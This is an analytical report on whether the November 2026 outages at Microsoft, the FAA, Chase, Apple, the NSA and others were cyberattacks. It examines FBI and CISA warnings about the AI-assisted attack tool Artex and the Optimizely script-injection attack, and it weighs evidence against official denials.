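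The FBI says Artex produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, and that could overload an old or small server without the attacker intending it. But even 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute is only about 48 a second, spread across many customers, which is very little for a service as large as Microsoft's. Microsoft and the FAA have also traced the traffic that overwhelmed their systems to other sources.

A victim might also switch off its own systems to contain an intruder. Greig links to a report that ConnectWise suspended its cloud backup service because of the attack on it. An operator that does this knows it is under attack. If one of the November failures had begun this way, the operator would have had to invent a different cause, such as Apple's internal update, and keep the real one secret.

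The table compares each failure with the attacks the FBI described.

| Failure | Closest resemblance to the Artex attacks | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Artex users had targeted cloud services | Microsoft blames its own code change from July, before the first known malicious use of Artex |
| FAA | The FBI lists government among the targets | The trouble followed a contractor's installation of a router |
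| JPMorgan Chase | Artex users had attacked banks and other financial firms in South Korea | Chase's payments slowed down, while the Korean attackers stole data |
| United Airlines | None known; airlines are not among the sectors the FBI lists | Crew communications failed |
| Apple | The FBI lists technology companies among the targets | Apple blames its own update |
| Marriott | Thousands of sign-in attempts could disturb a sign-in system | Marriott's review found no sign of a cybersecurity cause |
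| NSA | The FBI lists government among the targets | Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, where Artex users look for weak points |

Marriott's failure is the hardest to distinguish from an Artex attack by its symptoms, and the FBI official's list didn't include it. But nobody has reported the bursts of attempts that such an attack would have left in Marriott's records.

Skinner had mentioned a JPMorgan Chase customer data incident in an earlier article. That incident resembles the FBI's description more closely than the bank's outage does, because it involved data. There is no public evidence that Artex was involved in that incident either.

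The overlap between the sectors named in the FBI's warning and those affected by the outages is weak evidence that the warning was about the outages. The FBI names ten sectors, including finance, government, technology, energy, healthcare and telecommunications. Almost any outage big enough to make the national news would affect at least one of them.

### Why the timing proves little

Distributed Thinking Systems' *ARTEX and the November Outages* (2026), a blog post published the day after the clarification, argues that timing alone is not enough to link the warning to the outages, and the dates support this view.

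Hackers had been using Artex since at least August, so any outage in the autumn would have coincided with Artex attacks somewhere, whether or not Artex had caused it. Downdetector typically records five large US outages in 30 days, a rate that would produce about 17 in the 104 days between 1 August and 13 November.

If Artex were causing outages, there should have been more of them as the tool spread. Most of the consoles in the larger count first appeared after 8 October, yet Downdetector recorded four large outages in the 30 days to 17 November, slightly fewer than usual. A count this small can't rule out that Artex caused one of them, but it makes it unlikely that AI-assisted hackers had begun taking down many major services.

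The notice's date looks more suspicious because the FBI published it in the middle of the failures, but federal warnings about cyberattacks were frequent in November. The warning about industrial refrigeration came out on 5 November, the FLASH on 13 November and a warning about AI hacking tools on 30 November. Every day that month except the 21st and 22nd was within a week of one of these, so a cluster of outages at almost any time in November would have been close to a federal warning.

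The FBI also used research that predated the outages. Microsoft had described the ConnectWise attack on 21 October, including the break-ins that took under three hours, and researchers had counted the exposed consoles by early November. The hacking campaign was three months old, and the FBI is very unlikely to have discovered it in the one day between Microsoft's failure and the FLASH.

The notice was still a legitimate reason to take the possibility of an attack a little more seriously, because it showed that hackers were using a fast, cheap tool against the kinds of organisations that failed. That makes attacks more likely in general, but it isn't evidence about the cause of any particular outage, so people were wrong to treat the FLASH as a clue to what had happened at Chase or Apple.

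### The warnings of 30 November and 5 December

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) covers AI tools that automate attacks, and names Artex and four others. CISA says it has "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving such tools in the United States. The victims include civilian federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

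*CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected, so "numerous" could mean a dozen or several hundred. The Hacker News points out that CISA also doesn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. The FBI's account of ConnectWise got the same distinction wrong.

CISA was clearer about what had changed, saying that the tools use the same methods against the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more organisations. A disguised Artex attack on the November services would therefore probably have left the kinds of traces investigators already knew how to look for, which makes such an attack somewhat less plausible. This supports Clayton's reliance on familiar signs, at least for this class of tool.

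On Saturday 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) updated the FLASH and extended it to other AI tools. The FBI called Artex one example of a shift towards "largely automated cyberattacks" and added law enforcement to the list of targets. It said the campaigns had been under way since at least October, but AI-assisted attacks must have begun earlier, since the FLASH had traced malicious use of Artex to August.

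The announcement names no victims, and Skinner notes that it also doesn't identify the attackers or report any arrests. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, counts 102 internet addresses that the FBI links to the activity. An operator that kept its records from November could search them for those addresses. A match would justify further investigation but wouldn't prove an attack, because cloud companies reassign addresses and an innocent customer may now have one that an attacker once used.

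#### How much people direct the attacks

Nothing in the FBI's or CISA's warnings supports the idea some people had in November that AI agents were attacking the country on their own initiative. In the FLASH, the FBI says that Artex needs "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting", so a person still sets the objective. The Hacker News reports that in the campaigns documented so far, people also chose the targets and oversaw the attacks.

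*AI, Scripts, Operator*, by the security company Huntress, also found that records from the ConnectWise attack were consistent with scripted tools steered by an operator. Huntress sells protection against such attacks, but this finding makes the threat sound less exotic, so it doesn't obviously help the company's sales. "Largely automated" therefore describes how much of the work the software does after somebody has chosen a target.

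#### Victims that other officials named

Unnamed officials have given more specific details than the FBI's public notices. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report of 4 December on intrusions into the FBI's National Crime Information Center and an unclassified system that the CIA and other spy agencies use. Bosch's *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (2026) names the Department of Agriculture as another place where officials believe attackers used Artex.

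The Agriculture case comes closest to linking Artex with disrupted services. Skinner lists the department among the organisations whose systems had trouble in November, and says that it reported a cybersecurity incident. An Artex intrusion may well have accompanied a disruption there. But the department wasn't one of the seven operators whose services failed between 12 and 17 November, so its case isn't evidence about theirs. Given the department's case, the claim that Artex attackers only steal data would be too simple a reason to rule out an attack in the next outage.

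The FBI's advice may also make future outages harder to interpret. Because AI-assisted attacks move quickly, the FBI wants organisations to let software isolate affected systems and cancel stolen credentials automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. This could stop an intruder within minutes, but a false alarm could take a healthy system offline, and customers would see the same error message in both cases.

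## The attack on the websites of 178 organisations

An attacker did hit many well-known organisations during the outages, but their services kept working. On Monday 16 November, the day JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had trouble, visitors to the websites of CNN, the BBC, Zoom, HSBC, IKEA and many others received malicious code along with the pages they opened. The code came through Optimizely, whose software those sites use to test new designs.

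The most detailed account is by Helme (2026), in *World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely*, a blog post for Report URI, a firm that monitors website scripts, the small programs a visitor's browser downloads with a page. Helme published his findings at about 5:45 p.m. Eastern time on the Monday, and most news organisations followed on Tuesday 17 November. Apple's and Marriott's services also failed that Tuesday, so readers could easily take the attack for another in the series of failures. Matthews (2026), in *Cyber attack hits 178 major websites*, explained that nobody had hacked 178 organisations separately, though his title could give that impression.

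Report URI checked 1,611 Optimizely scripts and found the malicious code in 188 of them, or about 12%, belonging to 178 organisations. The true number of affected scripts is probably higher, because the firm could check only those it found in time, according to The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026). But the list that Matthews reproduces has fewer than 178 separate companies, because it counts 11 national HSBC sites and eight Levi's sites individually.

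None of the seven organisations whose services failed between 12 and 17 November is on that list.

### How the code reached visitors

Companies use Optimizely to compare versions of a web page, for example by showing some visitors a green button and others a blue one. To do this, a company adds a line to its pages that makes each visitor's browser download and run a script from Optimizely. The script has a field called Project JavaScript, where the company can add its own code.

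The attacker used that field as follows:

1. The attacker exploited a flaw in Optimizely's sign-up process, as Southern (2026), in *Optimizely Says Attacker Used A Signup Flaw To Inject Malware*, reports. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-132224* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, this made it possible to pose as existing users at Optimizely's customers.
2. The attacker added a few lines to the customers' Project JavaScript and left the rest of each script alone.
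3. When someone opened Zoom's homepage, for instance, their browser downloaded the altered script from Optimizely's usual address.
4. In most cases, the added lines made the browser download a second program from the attacker's server and run it.

This was a supply-chain attack, like the one on ConnectWise in October. The attacker didn't need to break into Zoom or the BBC, because their pages already ran whatever code came from Optimizely. Even companies that served the script from their own web addresses passed on the attacker's code, because they copied the script from the same Optimizely project.

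Visitors didn't have to click on anything. Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, said that companies load Optimizely's script as early as possible, without waiting for visitors to agree to tracking (Krebs, 2026, *Attackers Used Optimizely to A/B Test Malware on Top Websites*). If they loaded it later, a visitor might see the green button turn blue.

A website can limit the damage with a content security policy, a list of the addresses from which browsers may load code for that site. Such a policy would not normally have stopped Optimizely's script, but it could have stopped the second program. Krebs reports that 68 of the affected sites had no policy, and another 50 had one that allowed both the program and the theft of data. Only 24 had a policy that fully blocked the program, so the attack probably did little or no harm to visitors to those sites.

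Site owners also find it hard to notice that a supplier's script has changed for the worse. *Reflecting on the Optimizely Incident and Why We Keep Failing* (Helme, 2026) points out that suppliers change their scripts all the time to add features or fix bugs. Browsers can reject a script if its digital fingerprint differs from the one the site owner recorded, but Optimizely's script changes whenever a customer edits a setting, so the owner would have to update the fingerprint each time or the test would stop working.

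### What the attacker took

When a visitor was about to send cryptocurrency, the second program could replace the recipient's address with the attacker's. It also copied card details from payment forms, took screenshots and stole cookies, the small files that can keep a user signed in to a website. On iPhones and iPads, it loaded Coruna and DarkSword, two kits that can take full control of a device with outdated software as soon as its owner opens an infected page.

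The attacker kept working on the program during the attack and rebuilt it 26 times that day. Helme's timeline, converted here to Eastern time, begins on Sunday night:

- **Sunday, 9:21 p.m.:** An online archive saved the last clean copy of the BBC's Optimizely script.
- **Sunday, 11:21 p.m.:** The BBC's script contained malicious code, the first case Report URI found.
- **Monday, 3:28 a.m.:** The program that swapped cryptocurrency addresses appeared on the BBC's site.
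- **Monday, 6:20 a.m.:** Zoom's script changed.
- **Monday, about 3:40 p.m.:** A mass clean-up began.
- **Monday, 3:56 p.m.:** 169 of the 188 scripts still contained the code.
- **Monday, 4:52 p.m.:** Only the script of the British telecoms company TalkTalk still contained it.

The attack therefore lasted about 17 and a half hours, and perhaps up to two hours longer, because it could have begun any time after the archive saved the clean copy.

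According to Matthews, Report URI traced about $7,040 in cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallets. Krebs puts the sum at around $7,500, and the difference may come from exchange rates or later payments. Either figure works out at roughly $40 for each organisation, which is very little for an attack on so many famous sites. But both figures cover only cryptocurrency, which researchers can trace because the ledger of payments is public. Helme said in Greig (2026), *Website management platform Optimizely confirms hackers put malicious code into customer sites*, that his firm could not see how many cards, cookies or screenshots the attacker had stolen, or how many devices the kits had infected. Thieves can also use or sell card numbers weeks later, so an estimate made on the first day would be low even if it included cards.

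The number of infected scripts can't replace these missing figures because, as *OPTIMJACK and Optimizely* (Singh, 2026) explains, it doesn't show how many visitors loaded the code or lost anything. (Some researchers call the attack "OPTIMJACK".) Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck gave Greig a more useful way to estimate the damage. The program could read card forms that a site had built itself, but not those that a payment company displayed in a separate frame. A shop should therefore find out which of its own payment pages ran the code, and when, and treat every card that customers entered there as exposed.

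Few of the affected companies have said what they found. Zoom switched Optimizely off and said on 17 November that it had "not identified any impact to customer data", according to ABC News' *Optimizely reports 'security incident' that involved malware in customer's digital products* (2026). IKEA was still investigating. Outage operators also made early "no evidence" claims like Zoom's, but Zoom, unlike them, acknowledged the attack.

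### How researchers found it

At least three groups of researchers examined the attack on the day it happened, using different evidence. Report URI compared the scripts that websites were sending out. Cynet, whose software monitors customers' computers for threats, noticed browsers connecting to the attacker's server and traced the connections back to Optimizely's script. Amirul Cyber (2026), in *CNN, Zoom, Fox News Served Visitors a Crypto-Stealing Skimmer*, named 15 affected sites in a post timestamped 10 a.m. Eastern. If the timestamp is correct, an independent researcher had publicly described the attack more than five hours before the mass clean-up.

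Researchers could work so quickly because the evidence was public. Optimizely's script went to every visitor, so anyone could download a copy and read the added lines. But in the outages, the decisive records were inside Microsoft, Chase or the NSA, where outsiders could not examine them.

Even so, outsiders could establish only part of what had happened. In his first report, Helme didn't explain how the attacker had gained access to so many unrelated projects. "That's for Optimizely to explain," he wrote. He considered several possibilities, including a break-in at Optimizely itself and a stolen password with access to many customers.

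Optimizely confirmed the attack at 8:02 p.m. on Monday, a little over two hours after Helme's post. Its notice said that an "unauthorized party" had exploited a vulnerability, and that the company had repaired it and removed the code. The notice left out details including how the flaw worked and how many projects the attacker had changed, according to The Hacker News. Optimizely then gave a more specific explanation, consistent with the first, that named the sign-up process. The company's admission is also more credible than a denial would have been, because a software supplier has strong reasons not to announce that it has infected its customers' websites.

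Removing the code from a script was not enough while the attacker still had access. After someone cleaned the script of the software company Smartsheet, the attacker infected it again with a version disguised so that a simple text search would miss it. Optimizely therefore also had to block the route the attacker had used, end active sessions and reset users' access. At Cloudflare in November 2025, websites had also recovered and then failed again, but the cause was a faulty file that its servers kept reloading. At Smartsheet, the code was different in the second infection, so somebody must have changed it.

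On 24 November, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Civilian federal agencies had until 27 November to deal with it, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026). Optimizely had already repaired the flaw on its own servers by then, so the agencies probably had nothing to patch. But CISA also told them to check whether attackers had got in, according to *米当局、「Drupal」など脆弱性3件の悪用に注意喚起* (2026), from the Japanese news site Security NEXT. The agencies still needed to do this because attackers could have stolen data before the repair.

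### Who was responsible, and whether they used AI

Neither Helme nor Optimizely has named a culprit, but Helme found earlier traces of what he believes is the same attacker. The first malicious code in the BBC's script loaded a program from an internet address that had appeared on Turkish websites on 17 September. From 13 November, the same address appeared in scripts from three other suppliers, Kissmetrics, StorifyMe and Minute Media, on sites including Fox Sports and the *Sydney Morning Herald*. The campaign was thus almost two months old when Microsoft's email failed, which makes it unlikely that anyone timed it to coincide with the outages.

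The attacker's choices suggest a criminal who wanted money. Anyone who can run code on a website can also change what visitors see there, and Helme gives the example of a fake BBC report of a nuclear strike. The infected sites included CNN, Fox News and the public broadcaster NPR, at a time when many Americans were already buying generators and emergency food. A hostile state that wanted to cause panic would have had a very good opportunity, but the attacker took a few thousand dollars in cryptocurrency. This doesn't completely rule out a state, since North Korea's hackers also steal cryptocurrency.

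The iPhone kits do little to identify the attacker, because many different groups could have had them. Greig cites the security company iVerify, which found that criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about 75% of its spyware detections.

There is no public evidence that the attacker used AI. Speaking about attackers in general, Helme told Krebs that those who can run code on a website still have to write a script that does what they want, and added, "Now with AI that's not a problem anymore." A programmer with an AI assistant could have made the 26 versions in one day, but a practised programmer could also make that many small changes unaided. The FBI official who spoke to ABC News on 17 November saw no connection with Artex.

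Nobody has publicly connected the November attack to an earlier break-in at Optimizely. In February 2026, hackers tricked their way in by telephone and obtained customers' contact details, according to TechRadar's *Top ad tech firm Optimizely hit by data breach*. Such details could help somebody pose as an existing user, as the attacker did in November, but an attacker could also have found the names of Optimizely's users elsewhere.

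### A quiet theft and a loud failure

The Optimizely attack was coordinated, since one attacker targeted many organisations in a single campaign. Officials who denied a coordinated attack that week were talking about the outages, so their denials could still be true. But someone who heard only "there is no coordinated attack" on 17 November could reasonably have felt misled after reading the news about CNN and the BBC.

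| | The Optimizely attack | The seven outages |
|---|---|---|
| Visible effect | Usually none; the pages loaded as normal | Error messages, delays or grounded flights |
| Motive | Apparently money | None, if the operators' explanations are correct |
| Traces | Nearly identical lines of code in 188 scripts, and payments to the attacker's wallets | Records of faults and changes, mostly in logs that only the operator can read |
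| Who noticed first | Probably researchers or Optimizely's own staff | Users and operators |
| How to find the cause | Compare the script with an earlier, clean copy | Find what changed and see whether undoing it restores the service |

A single attacker can leave traces that link many victims. In this attack, all the affected sites used the same supplier, and the code in their scripts led to the same few internet addresses. Nobody has published a comparable link between Microsoft, the FAA, Chase and the others, though outsiders can't search those organisations' systems as easily as they could read Optimizely's script.

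The infected sites kept working, so looking for outages would not have revealed this attack. Singh recommends that a company that suspects a quiet theft find out which pages ran the suspicious script and for how long, save copies of the script before deleting it, and look for connections to unfamiliar addresses. Visitors can look for card payments they don't recognise and check that their cryptocurrency went to the right address. These steps would not help much in an outage, when the urgent task is to restore the service.

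Optimizely's status page, where the company announced the attack, also describes an ordinary outage. On 5 December 2025, parts of Cloudflare's network failed for 16 minutes, which disrupted several Optimizely services (Optimizely, 2025). Cloudflare said the cause was a change to how its firewall reads web requests, made to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw, and not an attack. So a rushed security fix can cause an outage, as officials said had happened repeatedly in November 2026. The outage attracted attention immediately, whereas the attack through Optimizely ran for more than 17 hours without visitors noticing anything wrong.

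### JPMorgan's data leak and other intrusions

JPMorgan Chase had an outage on 16 November, which it blamed on a software bug. Hackers also leaked data on thousands of its richest customers, according to a *Newsweek* report to which Skinner links. *Newsweek* numbers its articles, and this one's number falls between those of its reports on the 18 November hearing and that of Skinner's own article of 22 November. The public therefore probably learned of the leak two to six days after the outage, though the hackers could have stolen the data much earlier.

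The two incidents differ in ways that suggest separate causes:

- **Effect:** Customers lost the use of a service in the outage, while the leak exposed information and is not known to have interrupted anything.
- **People affected:** The outage affected anyone who happened to need the bank that day. The leak concerned a much smaller and wealthier group, as one would expect if a thief had copied one particular set of records.
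- **Spread:** The outage also delayed transfers at other banks, which copying a customer list would not normally do.

This is reasonable but fairly weak evidence. An intruder who steals records can also damage systems, deliberately or by accident. Skinner calls the leak "separate" without explaining why. It would help most to know when the hackers took the data and from which system. If they copied it weeks earlier, or from an outside supplier, they are unlikely to have caused the outage. If they were inside the bank's payment systems on 16 November, the claim that a software bug caused the outage would need a much fuller explanation.

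Other companies disclosed thefts through websites that kept working. Greig mentions the cinema ticket seller Fandango, which had recently told state regulators that hackers had put malicious code into its checkout page. The hackers took card numbers, expiry dates and security codes, which are enough for a thief to shop online. The $7,040 figure for the Optimizely attack could leave out thefts like this.

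One intrusion that month did come with an outage. On 19 November, SMTPedia, the email news site that also published Touil's *Optimizely Script Hijack* (2026), reported in a headline that the software company N-able had confirmed a server breach "behind" an outage of its email filtering services, Mail Assure and SpamExperts. It is unclear from the headline whether the intruder broke the servers or N-able switched them off to get the intruder out, but customers would have lost the service either way. It was therefore wrong to claim that hackers had caused no outages that month. N-able's filters are far less well known than Outlook or Apple Pay, and they played little part in the public alarm. Unlike N-able, none of the seven operators had acknowledged a breach behind their own outages.

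## Whether attacks were ruled out too soon

N-able's breach made the news on 19 November, the day after officials had told Congress that the outages were not a coordinated attack. By then, several people had objected that nobody could know this yet. The most serious objections came from people who didn't claim hackers were responsible.

### What the doubters said

Sean Wiswesser, a former CIA station chief who had spent 28 years in the CIA and other parts of the US government, objected to how quickly officials had ruled out an attack. "Do we know that within a day?" he asked Shalev on 18 November.

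It was fair to ask whether an attack on the NSA was ruled out too soon. Its network failed on Tuesday 17 November, and by noon two US officials were saying there was no evidence of a cyberattack, according to CBS News' *NSA's classified internal network goes down, sources say*. But by the next morning the White House was circulating Clayton's much stronger statement, "This is not a cyberattack." The objection is weaker for Microsoft, which had been investigating for almost six days by then.

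House Minority Leader Jeffries said on 17 November that nobody could judge the cause until the Gang of Eight had received a briefing, Stanton reports. The Gang of Eight are the party leaders in both houses of Congress and the senior members of the two intelligence committees, who receive the government's most sensitive intelligence. Jeffries is one of them, so he was in effect complaining that he had not been briefed. Representative Himes, another member, said the next day that he had seen no evidence of malicious activity. That partly answers Jeffries, though he had also wanted the administration to brief the whole House and Senate.

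Vasant Dhar, the data scientist at New York University, was still dissatisfied a week later, telling ABC News that nobody had explained much beyond blaming patches. A full explanation would help, but an attack can be ruled out without one. The FAA can show that L3Harris's own technician installed the router without settling whether L3Harris or a router manufacturer was at fault. Dhar's complaint matters a great deal at United, however, because outsiders don't know what changed there, or whether anything did.

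### Intruders who hide for months

Intruders can stay hidden for years. In 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese government, had kept access to some American organisations for at least five years. It had broken into infrastructure such as energy and water systems, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a future crisis.

On 18 November, the FBI's deputy director told Congress that there was no indication of malicious activity behind the outages. By 21 November, the FBI was investigating an apparent hack of its own crime database, according to ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026). Both statements can be true, but a doubter could reasonably ask how well the FBI could rule out an attack on a bank's network if it had trouble protecting its own.

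Like data thieves, though, spies who want to stay hidden have little reason to crash anything, because an outage prompts engineers to search the logs. This makes a hidden attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a clumsy intruder might still break something by accident.

A search that finds no trace of an attack is stronger evidence against one if it was likely to detect a real attack. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators would find traces of a real attack within a day in 10% of cases, within a week in 60% and within three months in 95%. If they have found nothing, the odds that there was an attack are multiplied by the share of attacks they would have missed by then, which is 0.9 after a day, 0.4 after a week and 0.05 after three months.

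| Time spent searching without result | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an attack, starting from 30% | Chance of an attack, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.9 | 28% | 4.5% |
| One week | 0.4 | 15% | 2.1% |
| Three months | 0.05 | 2.1% | 0.3% |

These figures suggest Wiswesser was right that a day's search for intruders proves very little. But an operator doesn't have to wait three months to rule out an attack if it can show that its own employee made the harmful change for a legitimate reason.

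### Updates that somebody has tampered with

Apple blamed an internal update, but a sceptic could answer that a tampered update looks just like a bad one. The FBI's warning about Artex gives this some support. In a passage Stanton quotes, the FBI says the tool's AI agents have shown they can use exposed cloud credentials to modify systems that distribute iPhone apps, though the passage doesn't mention Apple's own systems.

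The best-known tampered update came from SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes software for managing networks. From March 2020, Russian hackers used its official updates to distribute a backdoor, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The attack was discovered only in December, when the security company FireEye investigated a break-in to its own network. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, and the company's stored source code was clean because the hackers had added their code while a server was turning the source code into a finished program.

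A clean change log is therefore not enough to answer the sceptic. Investigators would also have to rebuild the program from its source code and check that the result matches the program that failed.

But the SolarWinds updates worked normally, as the hackers needed them to. If a tampered update crashes a service, engineers are likely to inspect it and could discover the tampering. This kind of attack is therefore a much better explanation for an unnoticed theft than for Apple Pay being down for a morning.

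### Reasons to conceal an attack

Companies and governments have reasons to hide attacks. A bank that discloses one may lose customers, and a government may come under pressure to retaliate. Some politicians' behaviour in November could also look like concealment. Tangermann (2026), in *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing*, reports that Vice President JD Vance withdrew from a *New York Times* conference on 18 November to attend meetings in Washington amid the outages, and complains that the public had to make do with piecemeal information from anonymous sources. Silverman (2026), in *Mike Johnson opposes FAA shutdown probe as Democrats demand answers*, reports that the House Speaker questioned whether Congress needed to investigate the halt to flights.

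Neither man's behaviour is good evidence of a cover-up. A vice president would attend such meetings whether the cause was a hacker or a faulty router. Johnson argued that Congress already knew air traffic control needed more investment, and he expected its committees to get involved anyway. One committee questioned the head of the FAA two weeks later.

The technical explanation was also more embarrassing for the FAA than an attack might have been. CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions* reports that auditors had spent years criticising late, uncompetitive contracts worth billions of dollars while the agency's technology kept breaking down. The day after flights stopped, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York called for Transportation Secretary Duffy to resign. If there had been any evidence against Iran, Duffy could have blamed a foreign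 enemy instead of a contractor working for his own department.

Governments sometimes blame hackers when the evidence points to their own mistake. In January 2014, nearly 600 million people in China couldn't reach websites for 45 minutes, and the next day officials blamed a hack. Security experts thought it more likely that government censors had accidentally blocked every website in the world, according to Dark Reading's *Evidence about the 45-minute outage points to botched censorship operation*.

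A company that wanted to hide an attack would also do better to say almost nothing than to publish 15 pages of false detail, because investors could sue over it. Concealment is therefore unlikely at Microsoft, but it is harder to rule out at United, which gave almost no detail.

### What the NSA left out

The NSA's entire public statement was three sentences long. Besides routine maintenance and critical capabilities, it covered only the agency's assurance that its infrastructure had "multiple layers of redundancy".

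The failure seems to have been worse than that statement suggests. Sources said the agency had closed its headquarters to most employees by Tuesday evening (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). Disruption continued on Wednesday. People familiar with the network said it appeared to be working properly again by Friday 20 November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

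On the Tuesday, Clayton blamed maintenance affecting PHP, a programming language many websites use, and one of Matishak's sources said he was right. DiMolfetta describes the work as patching. Together, these accounts support the patching explanation for the NSA considerably better than the agency's own statement did, although nobody has said publicly whether AI found the flaw.

The agency's response also fits a technical fault. It staggered employees' arrivals because tens of thousands of people signing in at once would have strained the network, according to a source in Matishak (2026), *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*. If managers had suspected an intruder, they probably would not have wanted all those people to sign in, even in stages.

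Another of Matishak's sources said that the network had been unstable for weeks, which maintenance on a single Tuesday can't fully explain. The instability could have come from a failing system, earlier rounds of patching or an intruder. Only a senior official and an anonymous source have publicly supported the PHP explanation, and neither has released any records.

### First explanations that turned out to be wrong

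Engineers have mistaken an attack for a technical fault before. In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, Australia, began stopping when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. A contractor had recently installed a new radio control system, so the engineers reasonably suspected a faulty installation.

But the faults continued after they had checked the installation. An engineer then recorded the radio traffic and found false messages among the real ones. Vitek Boden, a former employee of the contractor, had sent them. Police arrested him in April, about three months after the trouble began. He had caused roughly 800,000 litres of raw sewage to spill into parks and rivers.

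This is an uncomfortable precedent for the FAA, whose trouble also followed a contractor's work on new equipment. Silverman reports that the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which could have passed for a deliberate flood of traffic. But the FAA says these came from the contractor's own router, whereas the false messages at Maroochy Shire came from an outsider.

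Chappell reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, later traced the trouble to 21 October, when an L3Harris technician first tried to install the equipment in Arkansas. His account adds detail to the earlier explanation without withdrawing any of it. It also makes it less likely that an attacker happened to strike on 13 November. But it can't rule out sabotage by someone involved in the work, because Boden's attacks also began soon after an installation.

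People have also made the opposite mistake, suspecting an attack when there was none. On a Monday in June 2020, customers of four US mobile networks reported trouble, and Downdetector showed complaints about Google, Zoom, Netflix, Chase and others. An account using the name of the hacker collective Anonymous speculated that China might be flooding the country with traffic, according to SC Media's *Outages draw speculation of DDoS attack on U.S*. Within about a day, experts had pointed to a change in T-Mobile's network. The Federal Communications Commission's full account, published four months later, found that an equipment failure had started the outage and a badly configured new router had made it worse.

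The harmless cause became known in a day, but the malicious one took months to emerge. This is probably typical, because operators want to publish an innocent explanation quickly and attackers try to avoid discovery. An innocent explanation therefore deserves more trust if it has not been disproved after several months. In early December 2026, the explanations for the November outages were less than a month old.

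### Doubts that evidence can answer

Wiswesser wanted more time, Jeffries wanted a briefing, and Dhar wanted a fuller explanation. Investigators and officials can provide all of these, and doing so could change a doubter's mind. Laura Loomer's claim that the country's leaders were lying is harder to disprove, because anyone who accepts it can treat a denial as part of the cover-up and an admission as proof of the attack.

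That reasoning doesn't work even for someone who deeply distrusts the government. Suppose 30 of 100 outages are attacks, and officials hide nine attacks out of ten. They admit three attacks and deny the other 27. They also truthfully deny an attack in the remaining 70 outages, so 27 of their 97 denials are false. Someone who hears a denial should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 30% to about 28%.

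So distrust of officials is a reason to give their denials very little weight, but not to become more suspicious because of them. A denial would be a reason for suspicion if officials were more likely to issue one when there had been an attack. In November, however, so many people were asking about hackers that officials would have had to say something whether or not there had been an attack.

### Whether the default will weaken

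Shalev reports that Senator Warner blamed hurried repairs for the outages, but told the television programme *Morning Joe* on 18 November that AI cyberattacks on America were inevitable. If he is right, it may become less sensible to assume that an outage has an ordinary cause.

In *Trust, but prepare* (2026), Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of the news site Axios expect failures both from attacks and from rushed patches and updates to old equipment. They also cite Google, which said that week that it had for the first time seen attackers use AI to find weaknesses and launch attacks with no human involved.

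Four days later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) published a bleaker assessment, based on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity. *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* reported that all of them expected constant, increasingly sophisticated and highly disruptive attacks over the next 18 months. The article also quotes the hedge fund Bridgewater, which was managing money on the assumption that an economically destabilising attack had a one-in-three chance of happening within a year. At the same rate, the chance over 18 months would be about 46%.

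The interviewees' unanimity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the journalists chose whom to interview. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and one of those named, Horacio Rozanski, runs Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services. Bridgewater's estimate deserves more attention because the firm could lose money if it were too high or too low. But the estimate concerns a single very large attack, which would hardly change the share of everyday outages that hackers cause.

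That share depends on ordinary failures as well. VandeHei and Allen's best case is a period of regular, random outages, because every company and agency will be upgrading its software and some will make mistakes. Suppose that 5 out of every 100 outages are attacks today:

- If attacks triple and ordinary failures stay the same, 15 out of 110 outages will be attacks, or about 14%.
- If attacks triple and ordinary failures double, 15 out of 205 will be attacks, or about 7%.
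- For half of all outages to be attacks, with ordinary failures unchanged, attacks would have to increase 19-fold.

The default assumption of an ordinary fault would therefore weaken but probably survive for most services. It could become unreasonable much sooner for particular kinds of equipment. In October 2026, Nextgov, the publication DiMolfetta writes for, reported that officials suspected Iran in a series of attacks on freezers at military bases. After that and the French supermarket attacks, it would be unwise to assume that several freezers failing together had an ordinary fault, though the assumption would still be reasonable for a slow banking app.

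Operators can also prepare for an attack without believing that one has happened. Saving the logs before restarting a server wastes little time if the cause turns out to be a bug, and the logs may be the only way to identify an intruder if there was one.

### Records that would settle the open cases

The FBI's warning about Artex lists evidence to preserve, such as records of sign-ins and account changes. Stanton's summary also mentions "previously configured" monitoring data. That wording matters because a company can't recover records its systems weren't set to keep. Many systems also delete old logs automatically, so some of the evidence from November may be gone before an investigator asks for it.

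A change log can show which account altered a system and when, but not whether a thief was using that account. A forensic review has to determine that by tracing where the person signed in from and what else they did. An independent investigation also prevents the operator from deciding which of these findings to publish.

| Failure | What remains open | Records that would help most |
|---|---|---|
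| Microsoft 365 | Whether the July defect was an honest mistake | The history of the July change, and a rebuild of the program from its source code |
| FAA | Who changed the router's settings between 21 October and 13 November, and why | L3Harris's work orders, the router's configuration log and a laboratory test that reproduces the flood |
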